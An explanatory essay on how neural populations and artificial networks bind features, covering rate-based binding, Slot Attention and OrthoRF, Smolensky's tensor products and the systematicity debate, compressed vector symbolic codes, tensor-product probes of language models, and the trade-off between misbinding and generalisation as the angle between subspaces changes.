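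### Firing faster

Roelfsema proposes that neurons bind an object's features by raising their firing rates together. When an image appears, the first wave of activity registers its features. Extra activity then spreads between neurons that represent parts of the attended object, through connections within and between brain areas. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* favours this account over synchrony partly because a receiving neuron can add up the extra spikes even if they are not precisely timed.

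Suppose attention to the left offer doubles the activity of its two units. With the units ordered left, right, high, low, a high offer on the left and a low one on the right give (2, 0, 2, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 2, 1). The swapped scene gives (2, 0, 0, 2) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1, 2), so the two scenes no longer produce the same activity. A decoder can also work out the unattended offer by elimination, but if there were three offers, the two unattended ones could still exchange values without changing the total activity.

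The curve-tracing experiments support this mechanism. V1 neurons with receptive fields on the target curve fired more than those with receptive fields on the distractor, and the increase began near the start of the curve and spread along it. Kirchberger and colleagues tested whether later V1 activity matters by silencing V1 in mice just after its first response. The mice could still see a striped patch on a grey background but could not pick out a figure from a textured background.

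These experiments test how the brain groups lines or regions into objects, which Greff and colleagues call segregation. They provide less direct evidence about how the brain pairs colours with shapes or values with positions. Firing rates also depend on contrast, so a bright object could be mistaken for an attended one. Roelfsema answers that attention barely affects some neurons, so comparing them with the others reveals the activity that attention adds.

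The larger limitation is that only one object can have the enhanced rate at a time. Roelfsema considers using several rate levels, one per object, but sees no easy way for other areas to pick out the second-highest, for example. He thinks the limit explains why people struggle to respond to two stimuli in quick succession. It also means that, like feature integration theory, the proposal needs something else to preserve the first object when the enhancement moves to the second.

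### Denying that there is a problem

Some researchers think the brain has no binding problem for these mechanisms to solve. Vincent Di Lollo called the feature-binding problem "ill-posed" in 2012, and Wolfe (2012) replied in *The binding problem lives on*. Scholte and de Haan have since revived the debate. They regard illusory conjunctions as a product of laboratory displays, which briefly show arbitrary combinations of features without the regularities that normally guide vision. They also cite their study of more than 300 stroke patients, which found no consistent link between trouble with a particular feature, such as colour or motion, and damage to the area that supposedly processes it.

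Arnold disputes their reading of that study, saying it did link selective problems with motion perception to damage in the right temporo-parietal junction and the right lateral occipital cortex. He also describes a display that changes colour halfway through each period of rotation, so each colour appears equally with both directions. But people see it as turning mainly clockwise while it is green, because they pair each colour with slightly earlier motion.

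In 2026 Roelfsema and Thomas Serre argued that seeing coherent objects generally does require binding, and Scholte and de Haan replied that brain areas can specialise without segregating features. But an area that doesn't segregate features can still encode them additively, and processing features separately may even help. Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han found that artificial networks with separate pathways for identity and location outperformed networks with one pathway, especially as the number of objects grew. The two-pathway networks still had to match identities to locations, and they used a map of relative positions to do so.

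Scholte and de Haan's appeal to artificial networks is also weaker than it looks, because networks can recognise objects well without keeping several of them apart. When Roelfsema asked DALL·E 2, an image generator from 2022, for a blue zebra and a red giraffe, it produced a red zebra and a blue giraffe.

### Slots and rotating features

Some engineers have therefore designed networks to keep objects apart. Slot Attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives each object its own vector, or slot. The network first turns an image into one vector per location. A fixed number of slots then compete for the locations. Each slot gets a score for each location, and a function called softmax converts each location's scores into shares that add up to 1. If two slots score 2 and 0, they get 88% and 12% of the location. Each slot then updates its contents using an average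 of the location vectors, weighted by its shares, and the process repeats a few times.

Other networks are based on the idea of phase. In the complex-valued autoencoder of Sindy Löwe and colleagues, each unit's activity is a two-dimensional vector whose length gives the strength of a feature and whose direction indicates the object. Their later network, Rotating Features, uses n-dimensional vectors, which leave more room for different directions. Both networks tag objects with extra numbers instead of timing, so the objections about spike timing don't apply. However, every feature needs n numbers instead of one.

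When a unit in Rotating Features combines several inputs, the strength of its response depends on whether they point the same way. If all the connections have a weight of 1, the strength before some final adjustments is

> ½ · (length of the summed arrows) + ½ · (sum of the arrows' lengths)

Two arrows of length 1 combine to give 2 if they point the same way, about 1.7 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The network learns by reconstructing its input image. Parts of the same object tend to occur together, and reconstruction is worse if their arrows cancel, so training aligns them. A separate clustering step then groups pixels whose arrows point in similar directions.

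### Orthogonal tags

Touska, Fagginger Auer and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoRF*, modified Rotating Features so that each object gets its own axis. They applied softmax to the n components of each arrow, which makes one component dominate. They also changed what the network minimises during training:

> total loss = reconstruction error + λ · (average squared inner product between components)

Each component is a vector with one value per feature. The inner product of two vectors is zero when they are perpendicular, so the second term pushes the components towards right angles, with a strength set by λ. If training works, each object occupies one component and the network needs no clustering step. The network then has a full copy of the feature units for each object, which amounts to a set of slots.

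The main test used images of four shapes that could overlap. Performance on the visible parts runs from 0, for a chance grouping of pixels, to 1, for a perfect one. With the same clustering step for both networks, the scores were:

| Dimensions (n) | Rotating Features | OrthoRF |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.653 |
| 5 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.713 | 0.997 |

OrthoRF does badly with two or three dimensions because a space can't have more perpendicular axes than dimensions. Rotating Features can fit four shapes into three dimensions because its directions don't have to be perpendicular. With five dimensions, one for each shape and one for the background, OrthoRF is almost perfect. Its lead there is small, because Rotating Features scored 0.993 when Touska and colleagues reran it.

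Orthogonality was not enough on its own. With five dimensions, the network scored 0.853 with only the new loss term and 0.628 with only softmax, both worse than Rotating Features with neither. With 20 dimensions, softmax alone scored 0.998, so the loss term seems to matter mainly when there are few dimensions. On simulated microscope images of stacked layers, OrthoRF separated the layers better than Rotating Features (0.991 against 0.955), even though its components were slightly less orthogonal in the middle of the network, with an average angle of about 80° against 82°.

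The largest difference appeared where shapes overlapped. On a measure of how well each network recovered whole shapes, including hidden parts, OrthoRF scored about 0.98 and Rotating Features about 0.80. Much of this gap comes from the readout method, since OrthoRF scored only 0.82 with clustering. Clustering assigns each pixel to one object, so it cannot score perfectly where shapes overlap. The score of 0.98 came from an earlier step in OrthoRF's last layer, before the network removes hidden parts, and a pixel there could belong to several shapes. OrthoRF still filled in the hidden parts, probably because it had learned what the four shapes look like.

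These tests mostly measure segregation, because all four shapes in an image had the same colour and the network never had to represent which colour went with which shape. Touska and colleagues avoided coloured images because Rotating Features becomes much less accurate with as few as five colours, unless it also receives depth information or features from a pretrained vision model. OrthoRF also takes about twice as long to train, and it occasionally puts several objects on the same axis.

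## Binding roles to fillers by multiplication

OrthoRF learns its perpendicular axes from images, but a designer can also build such axes directly. Smolensky (1990) proposed the tensor product for this purpose in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, replying to critics who doubted that neural networks could represent who did what to whom.

### The argument from systematicity

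In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists were modelling the mind with neural networks instead of rules for manipulating symbols. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that this approach could not explain thought. They observed that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A traveller who relies on a phrase book lacks it, because they can memorise one phrase without knowing how to say the other.

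Fodor and Pylyshyn next argue that thought must be systematic too, since understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. They see only one explanation: the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, so a mind that can build one can build the other. But they claim that connectionist networks have no such parts. A line between two units in a network means that one affects the other, not that one is part of the other. They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network, although a network might be the hardware on which a symbolic system runs, a possibility they call implementation.

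The argument depends mainly on the claim that a pattern of activity cannot have rearrangeable parts. It doesn't assume that people can understand infinitely many sentences, which a connectionist could deny. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider whether a system could manage without rearrangeable parts by building the role into each feature. "John loves Mary" becomes the set John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, which differs from the set for "Mary loves John". However, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" then has exactly the same six features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", just as the two scenes with juice offers had the same four. A more specific feature, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the sentences, but the system would then need roughly as many basic features as the language has sentences. They cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that the number of well-formed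 twenty-word sentences in English is about equal to the age of the universe in seconds.

### The tensor product

Smolensky treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the scene with two offers, the roles are left and right and the fillers are high and low. One group of units represents the filler with a pattern f, and another represents the role with a pattern r. A third group has one *binding unit* for every pair of a filler unit and a role unit, and the activity of each binding unit is the product of the two. The resulting grid of numbers is the *tensor product*, f ⊗ r. To store several pairs, the network adds their grids:

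> structure = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let high be (1, 0), low (0, 1), left (1, 0) and right (0, 1). A high offer on the left with a low one on the right gives this grid:

| | role unit 1 | role unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **filler unit 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **filler unit 2** | 0 | 1 |

The swapped scene has its 1s in the other two cells. The two patterns, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), are the same ones that separated the scenes when the four-unit code gained a unit for each combination. So with one unit per role and one per filler, the tensor product is a set of specialist neurons. If each role has one unit but the fillers are distributed patterns, it is a set of slots, with a copy of the filler units for every role. Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier connectionist schemes for structured data were special cases of this kind. In the most general case, both roles and fillers are distributed, and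 every binding unit can take part in every binding.

The conjunctive units in the palimpsest model of working memory are of this general type, with the bar's angle as the filler and the cued colour as the role.

Smolensky's reply to the argument from systematicity follows from the formula. A network with vectors for John, the girl, agent and patient can form John ⊗ agent + girl ⊗ patient, and it needs nothing more to form girl ⊗ agent + John ⊗ patient.

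The sentence about John, Mary, Bill and Sally takes an extra step. If the network adds up two clauses that both use the roles agent, verb and patient, it loses track of which agent goes with which patient. The remedy is to multiply again, so that each clause becomes the filler of a larger role:

> (John ⊗ agent + loves ⊗ verb + Mary ⊗ patient) ⊗ clause₁ + (Bill ⊗ agent + hates ⊗ verb + Sally ⊗ patient) ⊗ clause₂

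With 50 filler units, three role units and two clause units, this takes 300 binding units (50 × 3 × 2). New sentences need no new units, so the number of basic features does not explode. If the clause roles are "cause" and "effect", the code can also distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn note that even their enlarged list of features could not make this distinction.

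### Getting a filler back out

A network *unbinds* a role by multiplying the grid by a vector u with one number per role unit. For each filler unit, it takes the weighted sum of that unit's row, with the numbers in u as the weights. A single pair f ⊗ r gives f multiplied by the inner product r · u, so the whole structure gives

> f₁(r₁ · u) + f₂(r₂ · u) + …

To find what is on the left in the grid above, let u be the vector for left, (1, 0). Its inner product is 1 with itself and 0 with the vector for right, so the result is (1, 0), the pattern for high.

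Now change the vector for right to (0.6, 0.8). It still has length 1, but it is only 53° from the vector for left. The same scene gives a different grid:

| | role unit 1 | role unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **filler unit 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **filler unit 2** | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Multiplying by the vector for left now returns (1, 0.6), which is f₁ + 0.6 f₂, or high plus 0.6 of low. Smolensky proves that, with this simple method, the share of each wrong filler is the cosine of the angle between the two roles times the ratio of their lengths. A decoder that picked the larger number would still output "high" here. But if the right-hand pattern were twice as strong, the result would be (1, 1.2) and the decoder would output "low", a misbinding error. The same crosstalk helps explain why the palimpsest model confuses items of similar colour, whose role patterns are almost parallel.

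The network can remove the crosstalk by using a different u. The vector (1, −0.75), called the *dual vector* for left, has an inner product of 1 with left and 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 with right. Using it as u returns (1, 0.6 − 0.6) = (1, 0), which is exactly the left-hand filler. Smolensky proves that every role has a dual vector as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

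If every binding unit has independent noise of the same size, the noise in each number of the result is proportional to the length of u. The vector for left has length 1 and its dual has length √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, so the exact result has 25% more noise. Using the dual is still worthwhile in this scene because it widens the gap between the numbers for high and low from 0.4 to 1. Perpendicular roles would give a gap of 1 without the extra noise.

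Perpendicular roles minimize noise because they allow the shortest readout vector u. To return the left-hand filler at full strength, u must have an inner product of 1 with the vector for left. If that vector has length 1, u cannot be shorter than 1, and the only u of length 1 is the vector itself. This u excludes the other fillers only if their roles are perpendicular to it. For two roles of length 1 at an angle θ, the dual vector has length 1/sin θ, which is about 1.15 at 60° and 5.8 at 10°. Exact binding of arbitrary fillers requires only linearly independent roles, but orthogonality makes the readout simpler because each role vector is its own dual.

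Role vectors must be linearly independent for a decoder to recover arbitrary fillers. Suppose the role vectors for left, right and above are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Storing a pattern above gives the same total as storing 0.6 of that pattern on the left and 0.8 of it on the right, so no decoder can tell the two apart. A decoder may still be able to recover the fillers if they come only from a short list that excludes such scaled copies.

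### Each role owns a copy of the filler space

Binding by multiplication and binding by subspace are closely related. To see how, take the inner product of two bound pairs, by multiplying matching cells of their grids and adding the results:

> (a ⊗ r₁) · (b ⊗ r₂) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ r₁ⱼ)(bᵢ r₂ⱼ) = (Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ)(Σⱼ r₁ⱼr₂ⱼ) = (a · b)(r₁ · r₂)

Here aᵢ is the i-th number in a, and r₁ⱼ is the j-th number in r₁.

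For a fixed role r₁, the patterns f ⊗ r₁ form a subspace as the filler f varies. If r₁ has length 1, the inner product of any two of these patterns equals that of their fillers, so the subspace is an undistorted copy of the filler space. If two roles r₁ and r₂ are perpendicular, their copies of the filler space are orthogonal subspaces.

The angle between the role vectors determines how closely the copies align. Changing the left offer from low to high moves the activity along (high − low) ⊗ left, and the same change on the right moves it along (high − low) ⊗ right. If the role vectors have length 1, the cosine between these directions is left · right, which is 0.6 in the example above. This cosine is the subspace correlation that Johnston and colleagues use. If both roles have the same vector r, the total is f₁ ⊗ r + f₂ ⊗ r = (f₁ + f₂) ⊗ r, and the pairing of fillers with roles is lost.

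The tensor product predicts more than orthogonal subspaces. The angle between two roles fixes the subspace correlation for every feature of the fillers, so if an offer had a colour as well as a value, both would have the same correlation across the two sides. A brain could have orthogonal subspaces without this regularity, for example if it represented left and right values with two unrelated sets of patterns, but it would then lack the common format that makes objects easy to compare. With a tensor product, a network can unbind each side and apply the same value decoder to both results. A decoder that reads the left-hand copy directly is less flexible, because the angle that reduces crosstalk also weakens its response to values on the right.

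### How many roles fit

A tensor product with m role units and d filler units uses m × d binding units and allows at most m orthogonal roles. In general, a space of N dimensions can hold at most N/d orthogonal subspaces of d dimensions each. A population of 1,000 units whose fillers need 50 dimensions could therefore keep up to 20 objects perfectly separate. Using non-orthogonal roles does not raise this limit for exact readout, because exact readout needs linearly independent roles, and a space of m dimensions has at most m linearly independent vectors.

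A system that tolerates some crosstalk can choose from many more roles. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, notes that two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular, and that the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. For random roles of length 1 over m units, Smolensky calculates the average size of the crosstalk between two of them as

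> √(2 / (π(m − 1)))

With 100 role units, this is about 0.08. He then asks how many pairs the network can store before the sizes of the intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler. That number grows with the square root of m and is about 13 for 100 role units.

Smolensky calls this estimate very conservative because positive and negative intrusions partly cancel. The average squared cosine between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so if the network stores n fillers of equal length, the typical crosstalk is about √((n − 1)/m). With m = 100 role units, crosstalk is about 0.3 for 10 fillers and reaches 1 at 101. By this measure, capacity grows in proportion to m.

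Random roles let a network have a huge number of possible roles, as long as it fills only a few at a time. They do not let it store more at once, because perpendicular roles over the same 100 units would hold 100 items with no crosstalk. Memory with random roles also degrades gradually, since an extra item makes all the others slightly noisier, whereas a system with ten slots has to leave out an eleventh item.

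Smolensky distinguishes how many bindings a network can hold, which crosstalk limits, from how many it can create at once. Creating several at once requires a separate set of role and filler units for each, but a network with a single set can create them one by one and accumulate them in the binding units. He thinks human vision works similarly, since people maintain a rich scene but can bind properties to locations only in a small region at a time, over about 50 milliseconds. A tensor product memory could therefore provide the storage that feature integration theory requires after attention moves on.

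Nested structures need many more units, because each level multiplies the number again. The tensor product of five vectors of 25 units each, for example, has 25⁵ units, or almost ten million. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus estimated about ten million units for structures with five levels and judged the scheme "not impossible but not terribly plausible either".

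### Compressed products

*Vector symbolic architectures* avoid this growth by squeezing the product back to the size of the original vectors. They bind and unbind fillers and roles just as tensor products do, and *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) defines these operations for both together. In the 1990s Tony Plate developed one of the best-known versions, *holographic reduced representations*. When a role and a filler have three units each, their tensor product has nine cells, and Plate's method adds the cells in groups of three:

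> c₀ = r₀f₀ + r₁f₂ + r₂f₁
>
> c₁ = r₀f₁ + r₁f₀ + r₂f₂
>
> c₂ = r₀f₂ + r₁f₁ + r₂f₀

In every row, the two subscripts add up to the subscript of c, if counting starts again from 0 after 2. This operation is circular convolution. With n units per vector, it reduces n² products to n sums, so a bound pair is the right size to serve as a filler in a larger structure. A similar operation with the role vector approximately reverses the binding, but it generally returns the filler plus noise, even with a single pair in memory.

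Such a system therefore needs a *clean-up* step, in which a separate memory of all known filler vectors compares the noisy result with each one and returns the closest. Suppose the vectors are random, with n units and a length of about 1, and the system stores k pairs. The noisy result then has a similarity of about 1 to the right filler and about 0 to the others, with a standard deviation of roughly √(k/n). For 1,000 units and ten pairs, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the halfway point of 0.5 is five standard deviations from either value and mistakes are very rare. With 40 pairs it is 0.2, and about 0.6% of wrong fillers pass the halfway point. That is six in a vocabulary of 1,000, and any of them could score higher than the right one. The number of pairs a system can store thus grows in proportion to the number of units and falls slowly as the vocabulary gets larger. An uncompressed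 tensor product of two 1,000-unit vectors would need a million units.

Another scheme uses vectors of 1s and −1s and multiplies them unit by unit, which keeps only the diagonal of the grid. Multiplying the role (1, −1, −1, 1) by the filler (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying this result by the role again restores the filler, because each number in the role squares to 1.

With compression, perpendicular roles no longer guarantee orthogonal subspaces. Suppose the roles are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which are perpendicular, and the fillers are the perpendicular vectors A = (1, −1, 1, −1) and B = (1, −1, −1, 1). In the unit-by-unit scheme, A in the first role and B in the second both give (1, −1, 1, −1), whereas in a full tensor product the two bindings would be perpendicular. Such a coincidence is extremely unlikely with long random vectors, but the subspaces can still overlap.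 If the fillers span all n dimensions, each role's copy of them does too, so the copies cannot be orthogonal. If only ten fillers are in use among 1,000 units, each copy has at most ten dimensions and the copies will be nearly orthogonal. A brain that used a compressed code could therefore appear to have orthogonal subspaces in an experiment with only a handful of stimuli.

Even with compression, nesting has limits. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* proposes a fixed-size scheme called VaCoAl and acknowledges that collisions between stored items eventually limit how deeply its structures can be nested.

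### Does a sum of products have parts?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, quotes their definition of a constituent in a symbolic system: one expression is part of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce an instance of it. The written sentence "John loves the girl" meets this condition because nobody can write it without writing "John". A tensor product need not meet it, because the pattern for John may not appear anywhere in the summed activity. Fodor and McLaughlin accept that a tensor product has parts "in an extended sense", but argue that parts that are not actually present cannot cause anything, so mental processes could not respond to them.

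Aydede objects that they treat this causal claim as self-evident instead of arguing for it. He regards it as largely an empirical question, and mentions that David Chalmers claimed to have refuted it in 1990 with a network that processed structured representations without first extracting their parts. The algebra of unbinding is also hard to reconcile with the claim. If a network reads the agent role with its dual vector, the result changes when the agent changes but not when only the patient does. The process therefore responds to one part of the structure, whether or not that part satisfies the definition.

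Aydede concludes that whether the parts are explicitly present is a detail of implementation. He argues that if a network has structured representations and its processes are sensitive to that structure, it still has what Fodor calls a language of thought, though possibly in a new and interesting form. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini argues instead that tensor products can explain systematicity without implementing a symbolic system.

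Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that an explanation of systematicity has to show why thought must be systematic, not just that a network can be. They objected that nothing forces a designer to give a network the vectors for both "John loves the girl" and its reverse. Hadley rejects this argument and points out that if it were correct, probably no existing connectionist system would fare better than Smolensky's. The demand is also hard for symbolic systems to meet, since a programmer can write a grammar that accepts one of the sentences and not the other. Fodor was still not persuaded in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997).

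### Tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky designed his representations by hand, but researchers have since looked for them in networks not designed to have them. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, and found that tensor products closely matched the internal vectors of those that had learned to reproduce their input. It also concluded that the tasks then used to train sentence representations might not be enough to produce robust structure.

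McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, extended the method to large language models. One of their examples is a network that reverses lists of letters. An encoder turns the list into a vector, and a decoder turns the vector into the reversed list. McCoy and colleagues write each list as a set of letters with their positions and fit the formula

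> encoding = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

They adjust the filler and role vectors, the matrix W and the vector b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's. They then give this output to the original decoder instead of the real encoding. If the decoder still produces the right list, the formula captures the information the decoder uses.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, ran this test on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. The substitute encodings explained about 94% of the variance in the real ones, and the decoders gave the right output from them 99.97% of the time. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained over 90% of the variance in three models built to represent whole texts as vectors, and over 60% in three large language models. Zhang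 and McCoy suggest that the language models scored lower because their vectors were taken at the full stop, and training does not specifically shape those vectors to represent the sentence.

A good fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the formula is very flexible. If the role vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are roles, and the filler vectors at least as many as there are fillers, W can give every role-filler combination an unrelated pattern. A good fit would then show only that the contributions of different positions add up. Zhang and McCoy's experiments with analogies also test this additivity. They took the network's vector for 2 1 7, subtracted the one for 3 1 0 and added the one for 3 5 0, which should give the vector for 2 5 7. In experiments of this type, the expected vector was the closest to the result 99.2% of the time. A code that gave every combination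 an unrelated pattern would also pass this test if the contributions of its positions added up.

McCoy and colleagues have better evidence against a phrase-book code. They fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" appeared but never as the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. A phrase-book code would give no basis for that prediction. The result shows that the model's representations of "scientist" in different roles are related. It does not show that the model can handle combinations absent from its training data, which presumably included many sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

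They also tested whether editing a representation would change the network's behaviour. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, and the network behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is direct evidence on Fodor and McLaughlin's causal claim, because changing one filler's role inside a summed vector had the effect a symbolic theory would predict.

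Tensor products can also explain why linear probes work so well, since unbinding, like a linear probe, takes weighted sums of a network's activity. Zhang and McCoy built probes from their fitted formulas that performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies the idea to a board game, with the squares as roles and the colours on them as fillers. The probe could recover the board from a network's activity even though the role vectors spanned only a few dimensions. Role vectors cannot be linearly independent when they outnumber the dimensions they span, but the probe only has to distinguish the few possible colours of each square, not recover arbitrary fillers. In all these studies the researchers chose the roles in advance, whereas a language model may also use more arbitrary ones, such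 as the binding IDs that link an entity to its attributes.

None of these fits shows that the subspaces are orthogonal, because W can change the angles between them. McCoy and colleagues illustrate their formula with pairs of letters. A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, so the pair CA is the point (3, 1), and the axes for the two positions are perpendicular. If W leaves the first axis alone and tilts the second to (0.6, 0.8), CA moves to (3.6, 0.8) and the axes are 53° apart. The formula fits both arrangements perfectly with the same role vectors.

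## How the angle between subspaces sets two kinds of error

A population of neurons can encode two values along directions at any angle to each other. Johnston and colleagues worked out how this angle affects two kinds of error. A *misbinding error* means reading out the right values but assigning them to the wrong positions. A *generalisation error* occurs when a decoder that learned to read values in one position misreads a value in another. Widening the angle reduces misbinding errors but tends to increase generalisation errors.

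### Two graded values

Suppose the left offer has value x and the right offer has value y. As before, raising x moves the activity along v_L and raising y moves it along v_R. Both arrows have length 1, with an angle θ between them. If v_L lies along the horizontal axis, the activity on the two axes is

> a₁ = x + y cos θ
>
> a₂ = y sin θ

A decoder can divide a₂ by sin θ to get y and then subtract y cos θ from a₁ to get x. Without noise, this fails only when sin θ is zero, which means the arrows point in the same or opposite directions.

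With noise, dividing by a small sin θ magnifies the error. Suppose each axis has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The estimate of y then has an error variance of σ²/sin²θ. The variance for x is σ² + σ²cos²θ/sin²θ, which comes to the same amount, so the total is

> total error variance = 2σ²/sin²θ

The subspace correlation ρ is cos θ, so sin²θ equals 1 − ρ².

| Subspace correlation | Angle | Total error variance | Error variance of the difference x − y |
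|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| 0.5 | 60° | 2.7σ² | 4σ² |
| 0.9 | 26° | 10.5σ² | 20σ² |

The last column matters most to an animal choosing the better offer, because the choice depends only on the difference between the values. The variance of the difference is 2σ²/(1 − ρ), which grows faster than the total error because the errors in the two estimates tend to have opposite signs. If a decoder attributes too much of the activity to the right offer, it attributes too little to the left one. The sum of the two values remains easy to read even when the arrows are almost parallel.

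### A shared part and a conjunctive part

To calculate error rates, Johnston and colleagues simplify each value to high or low, which leaves four possible offers. An additive code first places the patterns for these offers at the corners of a rectangle. One side separates high from low and has length d_L, the *linear distance*. The other side separates left from right. A conjunctive term then shifts each corner by the same amount, in a direction perpendicular to the rectangle and to the other three shifts. As before, the *conjunctive distance* d_N, which Johnston and colleagues call nonlinear, is the distance between any two of these shifts.

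When the left offer goes from low to high, the activity moves by d_L along the side of the rectangle and by d_N in the conjunctive directions. The arrow v_L therefore has length √(d_L² + d_N²), and so does v_R. The two arrows have the same linear component, but their conjunctive components are perpendicular, so their inner product is d_L². Dividing by the lengths gives the subspace correlation:

> ρ = d_L² / (d_L² + d_N²)

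We can check the formula on the eight-unit code from the first section. A high and a low offer on the same side differ in two of the additive units, so d_L² = 2. Any two offers differ in two of the conjunctive units, so d_N² = 2. The formula then gives ρ = 0.5, which matches the 60° angle found earlier.

### The two error rates

Recall that the true and the swapped scene lie √2·d_N apart, and that a decoder confuses them when noise moves the activity past the halfway point. Let Q(z) be the Gaussian cumulative distribution, which is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The 16% error rate of the eight-unit code, for example, was Q(−1). The misbinding rate is then

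> misbinding rate ≈ N_S · Q(−√2·d_N / 2σ)

N_S is the average number of swapped scenes that the additive code would confuse with the true one. A swapped scene exists only when the two offers differ in both value and position. If the offers are drawn independently from the four, this happens a quarter of the time, so N_S is 1/4. If they always appear on opposite sides, they differ in value half of the time, so N_S is 1/2 and misbinding is twice as common.

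For the generalisation error, suppose a decoder learns from left offers only. It measures activity along v_L and puts its boundary halfway between the average patterns for low and high. When it receives right offers, only the linear part of their change from low to high lies along v_L. Measured in this direction, the gap between high and low shrinks from √(d_L² + d_N²) to ρ times that length, which is d_L²/√(d_L² + d_N²). The right offers lie on either side of the boundary, each at half this distance, so

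> generalisation error = Q(−d_L² / (2σ√(d_L² + d_N²)))

This version of the formula ignores estimation error, as if the decoder had learned the average patterns exactly.

### Dividing a fixed total

Suppose σ = 1 and d_L² + d_N² = 18. The total fixes the distance between a high and a low offer on the same side, so a decoder that learns and works on one side always has an error rate of 1.7%. The other two error rates depend on how the code divides the total:

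| d_N² | d_L² | Subspace correlation | Misbinding rate | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1 | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 17 | 0.94 | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 14 | 0.78 | 2% | 5% |
| 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 14% |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 50% |

The misbinding rates look low partly because they include scenes that have no swapped version. Among scenes that have one, the rates are four times as high, so a code with d_N² = 1 mixes up the offers 24% of the time. In the top row, the code has no conjunctive part, so the choice between the true and the swapped scene is a random guess.

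Full orthogonality has little benefit here. Raising d_N² from 9 to 18 lowers misbinding by less than half a percentage point, but it makes a decoder trained on left offers useless for right ones. With d_N² = 4, both error rates are 5% or less. Johnston and colleagues therefore see semi-orthogonal subspaces as a compromise. An animal with such a code could learn a stimulus's value from offers in several positions at once and apply it to a new position.

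### Why partly aligned subspaces can bind well

The misbinding formula contains d_N and σ but not d_L, because the additive part of the code is the same for the true and swapped scenes.

In the code with d_L² = d_N² = 9, raising d_L² to 81 increases the subspace correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 and narrows the angle between the arrows to 26°. The misbinding rate stays at 0.4%, while the generalisation error falls from 14% to about 0.001%. A code with d_L = 0 and d_N = 1 has orthogonal subspaces but a misbinding rate of 6%. One can therefore infer little from the angle about how reliably a population binds without also knowing how large its responses are relative to the noise.

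This is consistent with the table for graded values. A narrower angle led to larger errors there because the arrows always had length 1, so narrowing the angle also reduced the conjunctive distance. If the length can vary, the error variance of the difference x − y is 2σ²/d_N², which again does not depend on d_L.

Reducing one kind of error can still increase the other. Increasing d_N makes generalisation worse even when d_L stays the same, because it turns v_L away from the direction that both sides share. A larger d_L can compensate, but it requires neurons to have a wider range of firing rates, and that range is limited.

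### Common and private parts of a role

Tensor products lead to the same formula if each role vector has a part in common with the other roles and a part of its own. Let the roles be

> left = (a, b, 0)
>
> right = (a, 0, b)

The two role vectors have an inner product of a² and each has a squared length of a² + b², so the cosine of the angle between them is ρ = a²/(a² + b²). The fillers are high = (1, 0) and low = (0, 1), and binding them to the roles takes six units. Two units each respond to one value on either side, with strength a. The other four each respond to one value on one side, with strength b. A high and a low offer on the same side are a distance d_L = √2·a apart in the first two units and d_N = √2·b apart in the other four. Substituting these distances into the cosine gives ρ = d_L²/(d_L² + d_N²).

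With a = b = 1, the six units are those of the eight-unit code without the "left" and "right" units. A semi-orthogonal code can thus work like a set of slots, one for each position, plus an extra channel that adds up the values from all positions. The slots keep the offers apart, and the extra channel lets a decoder generalise.

A network that unbinds each side before decoding its value would avoid the generalisation errors that the angle causes, but unbinding requires the role vectors. A decoder trained only on left offers cannot learn how the right-hand copy of the values relates to the left-hand copy.

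### Testing whether a code is abstract

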